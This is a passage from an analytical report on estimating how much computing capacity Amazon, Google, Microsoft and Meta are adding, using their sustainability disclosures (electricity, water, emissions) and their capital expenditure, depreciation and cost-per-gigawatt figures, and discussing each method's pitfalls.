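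Together the four states account for about 35 TWh, or 39% of the 89 TWh estimated for all AWS data centers. An independent capacity figure suggests that this is plausible. S&P Global (2026) puts Amazon's self-built computing capacity at more than 7.2 GW in early 2026, with about 86% of it, or 6.2 GW, in the US. Computing equipment in the four states would have drawn about 3.5 GW on average in 2025, which is far enough below 6.2 GW to allow for other states and for equipment running below full power. The check is loose because Amazon also leases data centers.

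AWS (2026), a set of slides on the Oregon state government's website, gives 2024 water withdrawals in the state of 284 million gallons and a rate of 0.16 liters per kWh, which together imply that computing equipment used 6.7 TWh. The 2025 figure is 7.6 TWh. Electricity use therefore rose by about 13% (between 5% and 22% after allowing for rounding) while water withdrawals fell by 15%, so withdrawals alone would have wrongly suggested that AWS was shrinking in Oregon.

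AWS doesn't publish local rates for every location. Its *Indiana Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives only North American averages, a PUE of 1.14 and 0.08 liters of water per kWh. An earlier version instead gave design values, including 0.01 liters per kWh, under the label "Georgia". An estimate for Indiana would be eight times higher with the average than with the design value, so neither is a good substitute for a local measurement.

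### What size of deployment would show

Suppose a company installs AI chips that, with their cooling and other overhead, draw a steady 100 MW. With 400-watt chips and a PUE of 1.2, as in the imaginary data center, that is about 208,000 chips. In a full year they use 876,000 MWh, or 0.88 TWh. How noticeable this would be depends on which line it goes into:

| Line in the latest available figures | Electricity (TWh) | 100 MW as a share of the line |
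|---|---|---|
| Google, all data centers | 42.4 | 2% |
| Google, North America | 32.2 | 3% |
| Microsoft, North America | 20.9 | 4% |
| Microsoft, Boydton | 3.11 | 28% |
| Microsoft, Dublin | 1.31 | 67% |
| Google, Latin America | 0.64 | 137% |
| Meta, DeKalb (Illinois) | 0.37 | 235% |

The 100 MW deployment would be indistinguishable from ordinary growth in Google's total, which rose by 1.3 GW in 2025, 13 times the deployment's size. Google reports only water use for individual sites, and that would depend on the cooling. The deployment would need about 12 million liters a year at the rate of Microsoft's Dublin data centers, but 900 million at the Phoenix rate.

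The 100 MW deployment would stand out at one of Meta's named sites if it ran for a full year. It would add about twice the largest single-year increase at any of them between 2021 and 2024, which was 48 MW at Stanton Springs, Georgia, in 2022. If the chips started running at midyear, they would add only 50 MW to the first year's average, which would look like unusually fast but ordinary expansion.

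The same 100 MW deployment would be much harder to find in leased buildings. Meta's combined line for leased data centers grew by 101 MW in 2024, which could reflect one deployment of that size or many smaller ones. Microsoft's location table wouldn't include a deployment in a leased data center.

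## Why emissions figures are a poor measure of computing

All four companies publish their emissions, even Amazon, which gives no electricity total. News coverage usually leads with the growth in a company's total emissions, but this can mislead readers about which company is expanding faster. Google's electricity use grew by 37% and Microsoft's by 24%, yet Supply Chain Dive gives the growth in emissions in their latest reports as 18% for Google and 25% for Microsoft.

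Market-based Scope 2 emissions account for about 60% of the increase in Microsoft's total emissions. Without them, the total would have risen by about 10%.

### Microsoft's tenfold jump

Microsoft's reported market-based Scope 2 emissions rose about tenfold, from 259,090 tonnes in fiscal 2024 to 2,707,428 tonnes in fiscal 2025. Its location-based emissions rose by only 21%, roughly in line with its electricity use.

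The difference comes from energy certificates. In February 2025 Microsoft stopped buying "spot" certificates. It had bought these separately from the power, through short-term agreements with existing projects. It left them out of its accounts for all of fiscal 2025. Dropping certificates raises market-based emissions even if the amount of computing stays the same.

The regional figures are just as misleading. Asia's emissions rose from 232,566 to 2,048,573 tonnes, which accounts for about three-quarters of the increase. In North America, where Microsoft uses more than half of its electricity, its use grew by 26% but market-based emissions fell slightly, from 1,325 to 1,232 tonnes.

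Market-based emissions can also fall while electricity use grows. Between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2024, Microsoft's fell by 43% while its electricity use rose 2.8-fold. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* reports that Google's combined Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions fell by 2% in 2025, when its electricity use rose by 37%.

These are the latest detailed figures for each company:

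| Company and year | Electricity (TWh) | Location-based Scope 2 (million tonnes) | Market-based Scope 2 (million tonnes) | Location-based tonnes per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | 43.6 | 15.15 | 2.82 | 0.348 |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2025 | 37.0 | 12.03 | 2.71 | 0.325 |
| Meta, 2024 | 18.4 | 5.97 | 0.001 | 0.324 |
| Amazon, 2025 | not published | 21.82 | 3.74 | – |

Ernst & Young give Meta's market-based emissions as 1,358 tonnes, which is effectively zero. Google and Microsoft had nearly equal market-based emissions, although Google used 18% more electricity.

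An outsider can't work out electricity use from a market-based emissions figure, even with some knowledge of the company's clean-power purchases. Microsoft reports that it matched 34.5 of its 37.0 million MWh with renewable electricity in fiscal 2025. If the remaining 2.5 million MWh produced all 2.7 million tonnes of its market-based emissions, the rate would be 1.09 tonnes per MWh, more than three times the average for the grids it uses. The matched total probably includes purchases that count toward Microsoft's renewable energy targets but not toward Scope 2, where it matches purchases with consumption market by market.

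The companies also treat unmatched electricity differently. In Europe they can use a *residual mix*, the grid's average emissions after removing the clean power that other customers have claimed. In the schedules attached to Ernst & Young's review, Google says that no comprehensive equivalent exists elsewhere, so the same clean power may lower two customers' reported emissions. In the US, Amazon uses a partly adjusted average, while Microsoft uses the ordinary grid average.

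### Disputes over market-based totals

Critics have challenged the credit that companies take for clean-power purchases. In 2025 Computer Weekly covered a report in which critics said Google's claims of progress were "coming up short". Google had announced a 12% fall in data-center energy emissions for 2024, even though the data centers' electricity demand rose by 27% that year. Google disputed the criticism.

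Replacing market-based Scope 2 emissions, which credit a company's power contracts, with location-based ones raises Google's 2025 total from 18.8 to 31.2 million tonnes. Meta publishes both totals itself. For 2024, they were 8.2 million tonnes by the market-based method and 15.6 million by the location-based method.

The location-based figure is more useful than the market-based one for estimating computing because it counts every megawatt-hour, whatever contracts the company has signed. Defenders of the market-based method can argue that a company that finances a new wind farm deserves credit for it, but that argument is about responsibility for emissions. It is also weaker for certificates from existing projects, which Microsoft stopped buying after it "reevaluated" their effectiveness.

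The rules for reporting emissions may also change. Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* reports that Google began using certificates in 2025 that record the hour of generation, in line with a proposed change to the GHG Protocol. If companies had to match their electricity use to certificates hour by hour, a certificate for solar power at noon could no longer cover a data center's use at midnight. Companies that now match their use over a year would probably report higher market-based emissions for the same electricity.

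GeekWire's *The cost of the AI boom* reports that Amazon Employees for Climate Justice accused the company of pressing the GHG Protocol and another standards body to adopt weaker rules. The group was responding to the sustainability report Amazon published on July 1, 2026.

### Turning location-based emissions back into electricity

An outsider can calculate a company's electricity use by dividing its location-based emissions by the grid's *emission factor*, the average emissions per MWh. The result is accurate if the outsider knows the average factor across the company's locations, weighted by the electricity used in each.

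Companies that don't publish their total electricity use don't publish their average emissions per unit of electricity either, so an outsider has to use another company's average. This method can be tested on Google and Microsoft, whose electricity use is known. Dividing Microsoft's location-based emissions by Google's average of 0.348 gives 34.6 TWh, about 7% below the true figure. Dividing Google's emissions by Microsoft's average gives 46.6 TWh, about 7% too high.

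The close match is partly coincidence. In North America, Google averages 0.36 tonnes per MWh and Microsoft averages 0.30, a gap of about a fifth. Google's regional averages range from 0.17 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa to 0.50 in Asia Pacific. Moving the same computers from Europe to Asia could nearly triple their location-based emissions.

Emissions can also grow at a different rate from electricity use, because the mix of power on the grid changes. Between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2025, Microsoft's average emissions factor fell from 0.40 to 0.32 tonnes per MWh, so its location-based emissions rose 2.8-fold while its electricity use rose 3.4-fold. The gap can be large even over one year. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Microsoft's location-based emissions grew by 13% in fiscal 2025, while its electricity use grew by 21%.

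The factors are also out of date when companies apply them. For fiscal 2025, Microsoft used 2023 data for US grids and 2022 data for most other countries. If a grid became cleaner in 2025, the company's reported emissions won't reflect the change until a few years later.

### Amazon's emissions and its electricity use

The emissions table in Amazon's sustainability report gives only market-based Scope 2 emissions. The location-based figure, 21.82 million tonnes for 2025, is in a footnote to the schedule that Ernst & Young reviewed. Dividing that figure by Google's and Microsoft's average emissions per unit of electricity gives 63 to 67 TWh, or an average draw of 7.2 to 7.7 GW.

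This range covers the whole company, including warehouses, shops and vehicle chargers, yet it is well below the 89 TWh that Amazon's water figures imply for its data centers alone. Both estimates could be right only if the grids supplying Amazon emitted less than 0.25 tonnes per MWh on average, which is unlikely. S&P Global puts about 86% of Amazon's self-built computing capacity in the US. If 86% of Amazon's electricity use was there too, with emissions per MWh at Microsoft's relatively low North American average, and the rest was at Google's European average, the whole company would still have used only about 77 TWh.

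The emissions estimate deserves more weight because its only borrowed input is the grid average, while the water estimate depends on two figures that may cover different buildings. Amazon may be on cleaner grids than Microsoft, so 77 TWh isn't a firm limit, but 89 TWh for the data centers now looks too high. If, for illustration, other uses took a tenth of the 63 to 67 TWh, the data centers used about 57 to 60 TWh. The estimates for individual states may also be too high, since they rely on the same kind of water figures.

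Amazon's reported growth needs similar caution. Amazon says its market-based emissions from purchased electricity rose by 34% in 2025, which it attributes to data centers, electric delivery vehicles and the electrification of buildings. The same figure had halved between 2019 and 2023 and risen by only 1% in 2024. It depends partly on certificates, which Amazon buys separately when its renewable projects produce less than forecast, according to Ernst & Young's review of its renewable energy claim.

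Amazon's location-based emissions were 15.67 million tonnes in 2023, as Ernst & Young recorded at the time, so they rose by 39% over two years. If they had grown by 34% in 2025, they would have grown by only about 4% in 2024, which is hard to believe of a company that was building data centers quickly. An even pace would be 18% a year. Electricity use probably grew a little faster, at around 21% a year if the grids Amazon uses became cleaner at the same rate as Microsoft's. The data centers' electricity use probably grew faster still, if warehouses and shops expanded more slowly.

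Amazon could settle much of this by publishing more about its data centers' power. McDonnell (2026) reports in *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says* that the company declined to disclose the exact mix of power sources.

### Capital goods as a sign of hardware purchases

Scope 3 includes a category for capital goods, which covers the emissions from making servers, buildings and other long-lived assets. A company counts all of these emissions in the year it acquires the asset, instead of spreading them over the asset's life. A large purchase of AI servers should therefore raise emissions in this category before the servers have used a full year of electricity.

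Microsoft's capital goods emissions rose 44%, from 6.3 million tonnes in fiscal 2024 to 9.0 million in fiscal 2025. Amazon's rose 43% in 2025, from 11.8 million to 17.0 million tonnes. Both increases are consistent with a surge in construction and hardware buying. Capital goods emissions give an earlier sign of this expansion than electricity use does, but a later one than financial accounts. Microsoft's fiscal 2025 figure covers purchases from July 2024 to June 2025 and came out in July 2026, long after its quarterly accounts had shown the spending.

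Google's figure is less clear because the company, citing business confidentiality, combines emissions from capital goods with those from the use of products it has sold, such as phones. The combined figure for 2025 was 9.0 million tonnes. Google says that product use is not a material part of its Scope 3 emissions, so most of that total must come from capital goods.

Much of the reported emissions total has nothing to do with chips. The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* puts emissions from Google's data-center construction at roughly 2.3 million tonnes in 2025, about a quarter of the combined line. Amazon's category also includes vehicles and warehouses, and its sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, told McDonnell that data-center construction materials had become a big problem. A company could buy the same number of servers and report lower emissions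 because it used cleaner concrete.

### Spending-based and product-based estimates

Companies cannot meter the factories that make their servers, so they estimate their capital goods emissions. A *spending-based* method multiplies the money spent by the industry's average emissions per dollar. Suppose a company buys 1,000 servers at $40,000 each, and the average is 0.2 kilograms per dollar. The estimate is 8,000 tonnes. If the price rises to $60,000 the next year, the estimate for the same purchase is 12,000 tonnes, although the company has bought no more computing.

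A *product-based* method, usually called life cycle assessment, adds up the emissions from a server's materials and manufacturing. If that comes to 10 tonnes per server, the estimate is 10,000 tonnes in both years, whatever the price. But if a company switched from the spending-based method while prices stayed at $40,000, and didn't recalculate the earlier year, its reported emissions would rise 25%, from 8,000 to 10,000 tonnes, solely because of the change in method.

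In practice the companies mix spending-based and product-based estimates. According to its *Carbon Methodology* (2025), Amazon first estimates emissions from spending, then refines the estimate with product-based models where it can. AWS says its hardware estimates no longer rely on spending alone. Google uses product-based models for the components that cause most of its hardware emissions and fills gaps with spending data.

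Microsoft has used product-based estimates for its cloud servers since fiscal 2024. For other capital goods, it asks each supplier for its emissions, divides them by the supplier's revenue, and multiplies by what Microsoft spent with that supplier. This works well if the data are current. If a supplier doubles its prices, its emissions per dollar should halve, but Microsoft's estimate would double if it still used the older, higher rate. When a supplier provides no data, Microsoft uses British industry averages published in 2014, adjusted for inflation and exchange rates.

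Energy certificates can affect these figures too. Google uses its suppliers' market-based emissions where available, so a chip supplier that bought more certificates could lower Google's capital goods emissions without making fewer chips.

Microsoft's 44% rise probably did not result from a change in method, because the company used product-based estimates for servers in both years and updated the earlier figure with its latest supplier data. The 5% increase in fiscal 2024 is more doubtful. Microsoft introduced the product-based method that year, and its notes on revisions do not mention applying it to earlier years, so the switch could have masked faster growth in hardware purchases.

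### Restated totals and Google's two Scope 3 figures

Companies also revise figures they have already published. Amazon's *2024 Sustainability Report Accessible Tables* put total emissions for 2024 at 68.25 million tonnes, but the next report put them at 69.55 million. The company's policy is to recalculate earlier years when its methods or data change significantly.

That revision of about 2% includes a much larger one to capital goods. Apex's *Verification Opinion Declaration*, from May 2025, gives Amazon's capital goods emissions for 2024 as 9.99 million tonnes, and the new report gives 11.82 million, 18% more. Amazon also lowered its 2024 figure for purchased goods and services by 0.53 million tonnes, which offset part of the increase. Comparing the 2025 figure for capital goods with the original 2024 one would show growth of 70% instead of 43%.

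Amazon has revised its emissions figures only as far back as 2022, so its totals for 2021 and 2022 use different versions of its method. Some of the apparent 9% fall between those years may therefore not be real.

Microsoft's totals have also changed. In 2025 Changemakr Asia gave the company's latest total as 14.9 million tonnes, up 24.3% since 2020. The 2026 edition gives the fiscal 2024 total as 16.2 million tonnes by Microsoft's own criteria, up 25.9% since 2020. If both editions used the same criteria, as the similar growth rates suggest, Microsoft raised the total by 9% but also revised its 2020 figure, so the growth rate hardly changed.

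Google's Scope 3 emissions for 2025 appear as both 15.9 million and 11.6 million tonnes because the two figures cover different emissions. The larger is the full inventory that Ernst & Young reviewed. The smaller, which Google calls "ambition-based", covers only the emissions it counts toward its climate target. Adding Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions gives totals of 18.8 and 14.5 million tonnes. The 18% growth reported in headlines refers to the smaller total.

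Google doesn't always make clear which emissions total it is using. Its *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* says that Google's products helped others cut emissions by an estimated 41 million tonnes in 2025, "roughly three times Google's own emissions". The estimated cut is 2.8 times Google's ambition-based total, but only 2.2 times its full total.

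## Capital expenditure in securities filings

Alphabet released its accounts for the quarter to September on October 28, 2026, when Google's latest electricity figures still ended in December 2025. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports capital expenditure of $51.4 billion for that quarter, up from $24.0 billion a year earlier.

The capital expenditure figure in a securities filing is a sum of money that covers offices as well as AI chips. Converting it to gigawatts requires the share spent on AI facilities and the cost per gigawatt, and the companies publish neither.

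### Where the number appears

Capex appears in the cash flow statement of a 10-Q or 10-K, usually on a line for purchases of property and equipment. Investors watch capex closely because subtracting it from the cash that the business generates gives free cash flow. Alphabet's operations generated $42.3 billion in the September quarter, but its capex exceeded that amount, so its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion.

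A note to the accounts lists the property and equipment a company owns and how much of the cost it has written off. The management discussion in the same filing explains changes in spending. Executives add details on the earnings call, including their forecast for the year, known as guidance. Some of the most useful information for estimating AI compute, such as the share of spending that goes to servers, comes mainly from these calls.

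The earnings release alone is not enough. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) shows that Alphabet's 10-Q has the same date as its release but contains much more. Only the 10-Q has the notes to the accounts, including those on purchase commitments and leases that have not yet begun.

### Four companies, four definitions

Alphabet's headline capital expenditure figure is the cash it paid for property and equipment during the quarter. If a supplier delivers $100 million of servers in September and Alphabet pays in November, Alphabet counts the purchase in the December quarter.

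Microsoft's headline capital expenditure figure is closer to the value of the assets it received. It includes assets acquired under finance leases, which are long leases that accounting rules treat much like purchases. In the quarter to September 2025, the figure was $34.9 billion, but Microsoft paid only $19.4 billion in cash for property and equipment. Finance leases, mostly for large data-center sites, accounted for $11.1 billion of the difference, and most of the rest came from the timing of payments.

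Meta's capex includes both its cash purchases and the principal it repays on finance leases. The repayments have added little so far, about $2 billion in 2024 on top of $37.3 billion in purchases. Meta therefore counts a finance lease gradually, while Microsoft counts its whole value at the start. A ten-year lease worth $10 billion would add $10 billion to Microsoft's capex in one quarter and roughly $1 billion a year to Meta's.

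Amazon reports cash purchases for the whole company, so its total includes warehouses, delivery vehicles and shops. On earnings calls it usually gives a slightly lower figure because it subtracts the money it receives from equipment sales and incentives.

The definition of capex can change how the companies compare. In the quarter to December 2025, Microsoft's headline capex was $37.5 billion, 35% more than Alphabet's $27.9 billion, but its cash payments were $29.9 billion, only 7% more than Alphabet's.

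### Spending since 2022 and the companies' forecasts

These totals, in billions of dollars, come from the companies' annual accounts. The Microsoft column shows only cash purchases because Microsoft's headline figure includes finance leases, which the Alphabet and Amazon columns leave out.

| Year | Alphabet | Microsoft (to June 30) | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31.5 | 23.9 | 63.6 | 32.0 |
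| 2023 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 52.7 | 28.1 |
| 2024 | 52.5 | 44.5 | 83.0 | 39.2 |
| 2025 | 91.4 | 64.6 | about 130 | 72.2 |

With finance leases included, Microsoft's total for fiscal 2025 was about $88 billion.

Capital expenditure includes more than spending on AI, so a change in the total can be misleading. Amazon's and Meta's totals both fell in 2023, but most of Amazon's decline came from its retail business, which was cutting back on warehouses after expanding them quickly during the pandemic. An outsider who treated Amazon's total as spending on computing would have wrongly concluded that it was building fewer data centers.

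Alphabet's quarterly figures show how fast spending has grown since then:

| Quarter | Capex ($ billion) | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 24.0 | 83% |
| October–December 2025 | 27.9 | 95% |
| January–March 2026 | 35.7 | 107% |
| April–June 2026 | 44.9 | 100% |
| July–September 2026 | 51.4 | 114% |

Alphabet spent $160 billion over the last four quarters, about five times what it spent in 2022. In the quarter to December 2025, Amazon spent about $39 billion and Meta spent $22.1 billion, compared with the $27.9 billion in the table. Meta had spent $19.4 billion in the previous quarter, according to MarketBeat (2025).

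Guidance for 2026 has also risen. Alphabet forecast $175 billion to $185 billion for the year in its February *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. Analysts had expected $115 billion to $120 billion (Invezz, 2026). Alphabet raised the range by $5 billion in the spring and by another $15 billion in July, to between $195 billion and $205 billion. That was still its forecast after the September quarter, according to ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026).

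Alphabet had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so it needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to land within its guidance range. That would be 23% to 42% more than it spent in the third quarter, when spending was below the $55.1 billion that analysts had forecast. The company may well manage it, but an estimate of computing shouldn't treat planned spending as money already spent. Alphabet has given no range for 2027, but its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, expects capex to "increase significantly", according to Huamani (2026) in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*.

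Of the other three companies, Amazon had 2026 guidance of $200 billion going into its July report, according to a Motley Fool article republished by Webull. Meta began the year with a range of $115 billion to $135 billion, or 59% to 87% more than it spent in 2025. When Microsoft reported in January, it said capex would fall in the following quarter from $37.5 billion, according to The American Bazaar, but gave no figure for the year.

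### How the companies break down their spending

Alphabet's total capex in the September quarter was $51.4 billion, though MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026) describes the whole amount as an "AI spending spree". According to S&P Global, Alphabet says about 60% of its planned 2026 capex is for servers and 40% is for data centers and networking equipment. If the September quarter followed that split, about $31 billion went to servers.

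Some of those servers are used for storage, ordinary cloud customers, Search or YouTube instead of AI. But part of the 40% pays for buildings and networks that AI servers need. The share spent on AI could therefore be higher or lower than the server share.

Microsoft divides its capital expenditure into short-lived assets, mainly processors for AI and general computing, and long-lived assets such as buildings and land, which can show changes that the total does not. Short-lived assets made up roughly half of its $34.9 billion in capital expenditure in the quarter to September 2025 and roughly two-thirds of its $37.5 billion in the next quarter. Total spending rose by 7%, but spending on short-lived assets rose by around 40%, from about $17.5 billion to $25 billion.

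Amazon's annual report divides additions to property and equipment by business segment, so outsiders can separate AWS's spending from that of the retail business, but they can't separate AI servers from AWS's other equipment. The segment figures also include property under finance leases, so they don't add up to the total in the cash flow statement.

Meta discloses the least about what its capex pays for. Its annual accounts list the value of its servers and network equipment, its buildings, and its unfinished projects, but it doesn't break down its headline capex in a comparable way. Meta's cloud business is not on the scale of the other three companies', so nearly all of its servers run its own products, but that doesn't mean they all run large language models. Early in 2025 its chief financial officer, Susan Li, expected most of that year's capex to go to the core business, which includes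 choosing the posts and advertisements people see. Much of this work also runs on AI chips, so an outsider's estimate of Meta's AI spending depends on whether they count it as AI.

### Unfinished projects and depreciation

Capital spending adds no computing capacity until the equipment is in use. Accountants record unfinished assets separately as *construction in progress*, though some companies use a similar label such as "assets not yet in service". When a project is ready, the company moves its cost to the ordinary asset categories and begins *depreciation*, which spreads the cost over the asset's expected life.

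Suppose a company's capital expenditure is $10 billion in a year and its construction in progress rises by $4 billion. Roughly $6 billion of assets entered service that year, including any the company started building in earlier years. If capital expenditure stays flat the next year but construction in progress falls by $4 billion, roughly $14 billion of assets enter service, more than double the previous year's amount.

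The change in the value of property and equipment after depreciation is another check on capex. Alphabet's rose by $75.6 billion during 2025, from $171.0 billion to $246.6 billion, according to OpenCapital's *Property, plant and equipment, net*. Capex was $91.4 billion. Subtracting about $22 billion for depreciation, which assumes the September quarter's rate held all year, leaves about $69 billion. The remaining $6 billion or so of the increase could include equipment that Alphabet had received but not yet paid for, so the cash figure for capex may have slightly understated what suppliers delivered in 2025.

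Depreciation shows how much equipment has entered service. The cash flow statement gives the total, but depreciation is harder to find in the income statement because Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists depreciation of technical infrastructure under "other cost of revenues", with items such as payments for YouTube content.

Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the September quarter of 2026, 49% more than a year earlier, while its capex grew by 114%. Some of this gap is normal, because depreciation reflects several years of purchases, but we can estimate how much recent spending is not yet reflected in depreciation. Alphabet spent about $146 billion between the middle of the September quarter of 2025 and the middle of the same quarter in 2026. Assuming that 60% went on servers with a six-year life and the rest on assets with a 25-year life, quarterly depreciation would have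 risen by about $4.2 billion if everything had entered service immediately, but it rose by $2.8 billion.

About a third of the expected increase is therefore missing. Part of the shortfall comes from older servers that have reached the end of their accounting life and no longer add to depreciation, even if they still run. Much of the rest probably comes from equipment and buildings that Alphabet had paid for but not yet put to use. Accounting for the fact that network equipment wears out faster than buildings would raise the expected increase and make the shortfall larger.

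This method depends on the assumed life of a server, and the companies have changed that assumption several times:

- Microsoft extended it from four to six years in July 2022.
- Alphabet also went from four to six years, in January 2023, which cut its depreciation that year by $3.9 billion.
- Amazon went from five to six years in January 2024, then back to five for some of its servers a year later because of the pace of AI development.
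- Meta extended the life of most of its servers to five and a half years in January 2025.

A $40,000 server adds $10,000 a year to depreciation if it is written off over four years, and $6,667 a year if it is written off over six. Alphabet switched its servers from four years to six in 2023, so its depreciation that year would have made its fleet appear to grow more slowly than it did. Capital expenditure avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how long a server is assumed to last.

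A server's accounting life is also a poor guide to when a company will switch it off. Amazon's decision to shorten the accounting life suggests that the company expects AI to make some equipment obsolete sooner. If chips leave service after five years instead of six, an outsider adding up past purchases has to leave out the oldest year. When spending doubles each year, though, that year is only a small part of the total.

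### From dollars to gigawatts

The basic conversion is simple:

gigawatts added = capex × share spent on AI facilities ÷ cost per gigawatt

The cost per gigawatt is the hardest input to estimate, partly because people use the phrase for different things. When it includes chips, it covers a complete AI data center. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put this cost at $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion would go to Nvidia. He sells the chips, so he has a reason to make the market look large, and his figure predates the shortages of 2026.

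Subtracting Nvidia's share leaves $15 billion to $25 billion per gigawatt for the building, power equipment, cooling and other hardware. The figure for Meta's 5 GW Hyperion campus is somewhat lower. The announced investment is more than $50 billion, or more than $10 billion per gigawatt. That is too little to fill the site with chips at Huang's price, so it presumably covers mainly construction.

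Costs per gigawatt can also be confusing because the gigawatt may refer to the whole data center or only to its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, $50 billion per gigawatt for the whole facility equals $60 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment.

Google's figures provide a check that doesn't rely on Nvidia. The average power draw of its data centers rose by about 1.3 GW between 2024 and 2025. A yearly average roughly matches the draw at midyear, so the increase reflects what Google added between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The growth rates that Rijo gives imply that Alphabet spent about $67 billion in those twelve months, or about $50 billion for each additional gigawatt.

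If equipment starts running six months after Alphabet pays for it, the right spending figure is the $52.5 billion for calendar 2024, which lowers the cost to about $40 billion per gigawatt used. Both estimates include spending on offices and ordinary servers, and both divide by the power Google used, which is less than the capacity it built. If the new data centers ran at three-quarters of their capacity on average, $50 billion per gigawatt used would be about $38 billion per gigawatt built.

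Amazon's figures suggest a lower cost still. It added more than 1.2 GW of data-center capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025 and spent about $39 billion. That is at most $33 billion per gigawatt, even including spending on warehouses. But companies pay for most of the capacity they add in a quarter out of earlier, smaller budgets. Some of Amazon's new capacity may also not have had its chips installed yet.

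A range from $35 billion to $65 billion therefore seems reasonable for Alphabet in 2026, with $50 billion in the middle. The top of the range allows for prices above Huang's estimate. For the share spent on AI facilities, 60% to 90% is a judgment, since Alphabet publishes no such number. Applied to the September quarter, these inputs give:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex ($ billion) | 51.4 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
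| Share spent on AI facilities | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Cost per gigawatt ($ billion) | 65 | 50 | 35 |
| Gigawatts | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The high result is nearly three times the low one, although the amount spent is known to the nearest million dollars. If Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026, the midpoint of its guidance, the same inputs give 1.8 GW, 3.0 GW and 5.1 GW for the year. Even the low result exceeds the 1.3 GW rise in Google's average draw in 2025.

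Alphabet has paid for these gigawatts, but they may start running months later. Some of the spending in any quarter also goes to finishing projects that the company began earlier.

### When chips and memory cost more

If prices rise, capital expenditure can grow without adding computing capacity. Suppose a gigawatt of capacity costs $50 billion, with $35 billion for chips and servers and $15 billion for everything else. A 20% increase in the price of chips and servers raises the total to $57 billion, so $50 billion then buys 12% less capacity.

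Rising equipment prices can inflate capex growth more than one might expect. If Alphabet's servers had become 30% more expensive over the year, with other prices unchanged, its September-quarter spending at the old prices would have been about $44 billion. Capex would then have grown by 85% in real terms instead of 114%.

That 30% is only an illustration, but prices have been rising in parts of the server market. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which makes servers, attributes growth in its sales of traditional servers mainly to higher average prices, according to StatementDog's *惠普企業 (HPE) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a translated transcript of its earnings call. HPE lists memory, storage chips and chip-manufacturing capacity among the main bottlenecks. It expects supply to improve in 2027 but a structural shortage to last for some time. Traditional servers are different from AI servers, and Alphabet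 can negotiate better terms than a typical HPE customer, so HPE's experience is better evidence that prices are rising than of how much more Alphabet is paying.

Shortages can also hold spending down in a given quarter, because a cloud company doesn't pay that quarter for servers it can't get. EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026) reports that Intel could not ship as much as customers wanted because it lacked packaging, memory and other components.

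When Alphabet raised its guidance by $15 billion in July, Ashkenazi attributed the change "primarily" to faster delivery of capacity. This is evidence that inflation didn't cause most of the increase, though higher prices could still have contributed several billion dollars. It doesn't show how much of the other $180 billion to $190 billion reflects higher prices than in 2025.

A new generation of chips can cost more per gigawatt but do far more work with the same power. The same spending would then buy fewer gigawatts but more computing. Even with a correct price index, an outsider should therefore decide which of the two to estimate before adjusting for prices.

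### Google's own chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and pays its manufacturing partners for them, so it avoids Nvidia's profit margin. A dollar of Alphabet's capex can therefore buy more capacity than a dollar of Meta's if Meta buys mostly from Nvidia. If chips and servers cost Google $20 billion per gigawatt instead of $35 billion, and everything else still cost $15 billion, the total would fall from $50 billion to $35 billion per gigawatt. The middle estimate for the September quarter would then rise from 0.8 GW to 1.1 GW.

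Amazon's Trainium chips have the same effect. Applying one cost per gigawatt to all four companies would underestimate the capacity of those that rely most on their own chips. The mix of chips also matters within Alphabet, which buys Nvidia's chips as well as using its own, and its filing doesn't divide server spending between the two.

Google has also started selling TPU systems to other companies. Goods for sale are recorded as inventory, not capex. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September 2026. Alphabet doesn't explain the increase in its earnings release, but it describes TPU sales there as a meaningful contributor to revenue growth. If the whole increase were TPU systems that cost $20 billion per gigawatt to make, it would amount to about half a gigawatt of chips.

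Leaving inventory out is correct for an estimate of Google's own computing, provided that Google does sell the chips. For an estimate of all AI computing, an outsider would have to find the chips in the buyer's accounts, at a price that includes Google's profit. A gigawatt of TPUs would then look more expensive, and anyone who used Google's cost to convert the buyer's spending into a number of chips would count too many.

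### Payments that don't match deliveries

Companies sometimes pay suppliers in advance to secure scarce components. Depending on the contract, the prepayment may count as capex before the equipment exists, or it may first appear among other assets. An increase in Alphabet's other assets used $7.8 billion of cash in the September quarter. If some of that was prepayment for servers, the $51.4 billion capex figure leaves out money Alphabet had already paid for hardware. When companies instead pay after delivery, the cash figure can trail the headline capex figure, as it does in Microsoft's accounts.

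Capex excludes assets that a company gains through acquisitions. Alphabet's $5.9 billion purchase of the energy developer Intersect in 2026 brought in about $5.1 billion of property and equipment, which the cash flow statement records under acquisitions. Capex also excludes most rented capacity. Alphabet told investors in July that it was supplementing its own data centers with more expensive capacity from other cloud companies, and those payments are operating costs.

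Adding up several quarters reduces the errors from payment dates, because a delay of a few weeks matters much less over a full year. According to S&P Global, Alphabet's capex for January to March 2026 came in slightly below forecasts, mainly because of the timing of chip deployments and construction milestones. An estimate from that quarter alone would have missed capacity that arrived soon afterwards.

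### Buildings without chips, and chips without power

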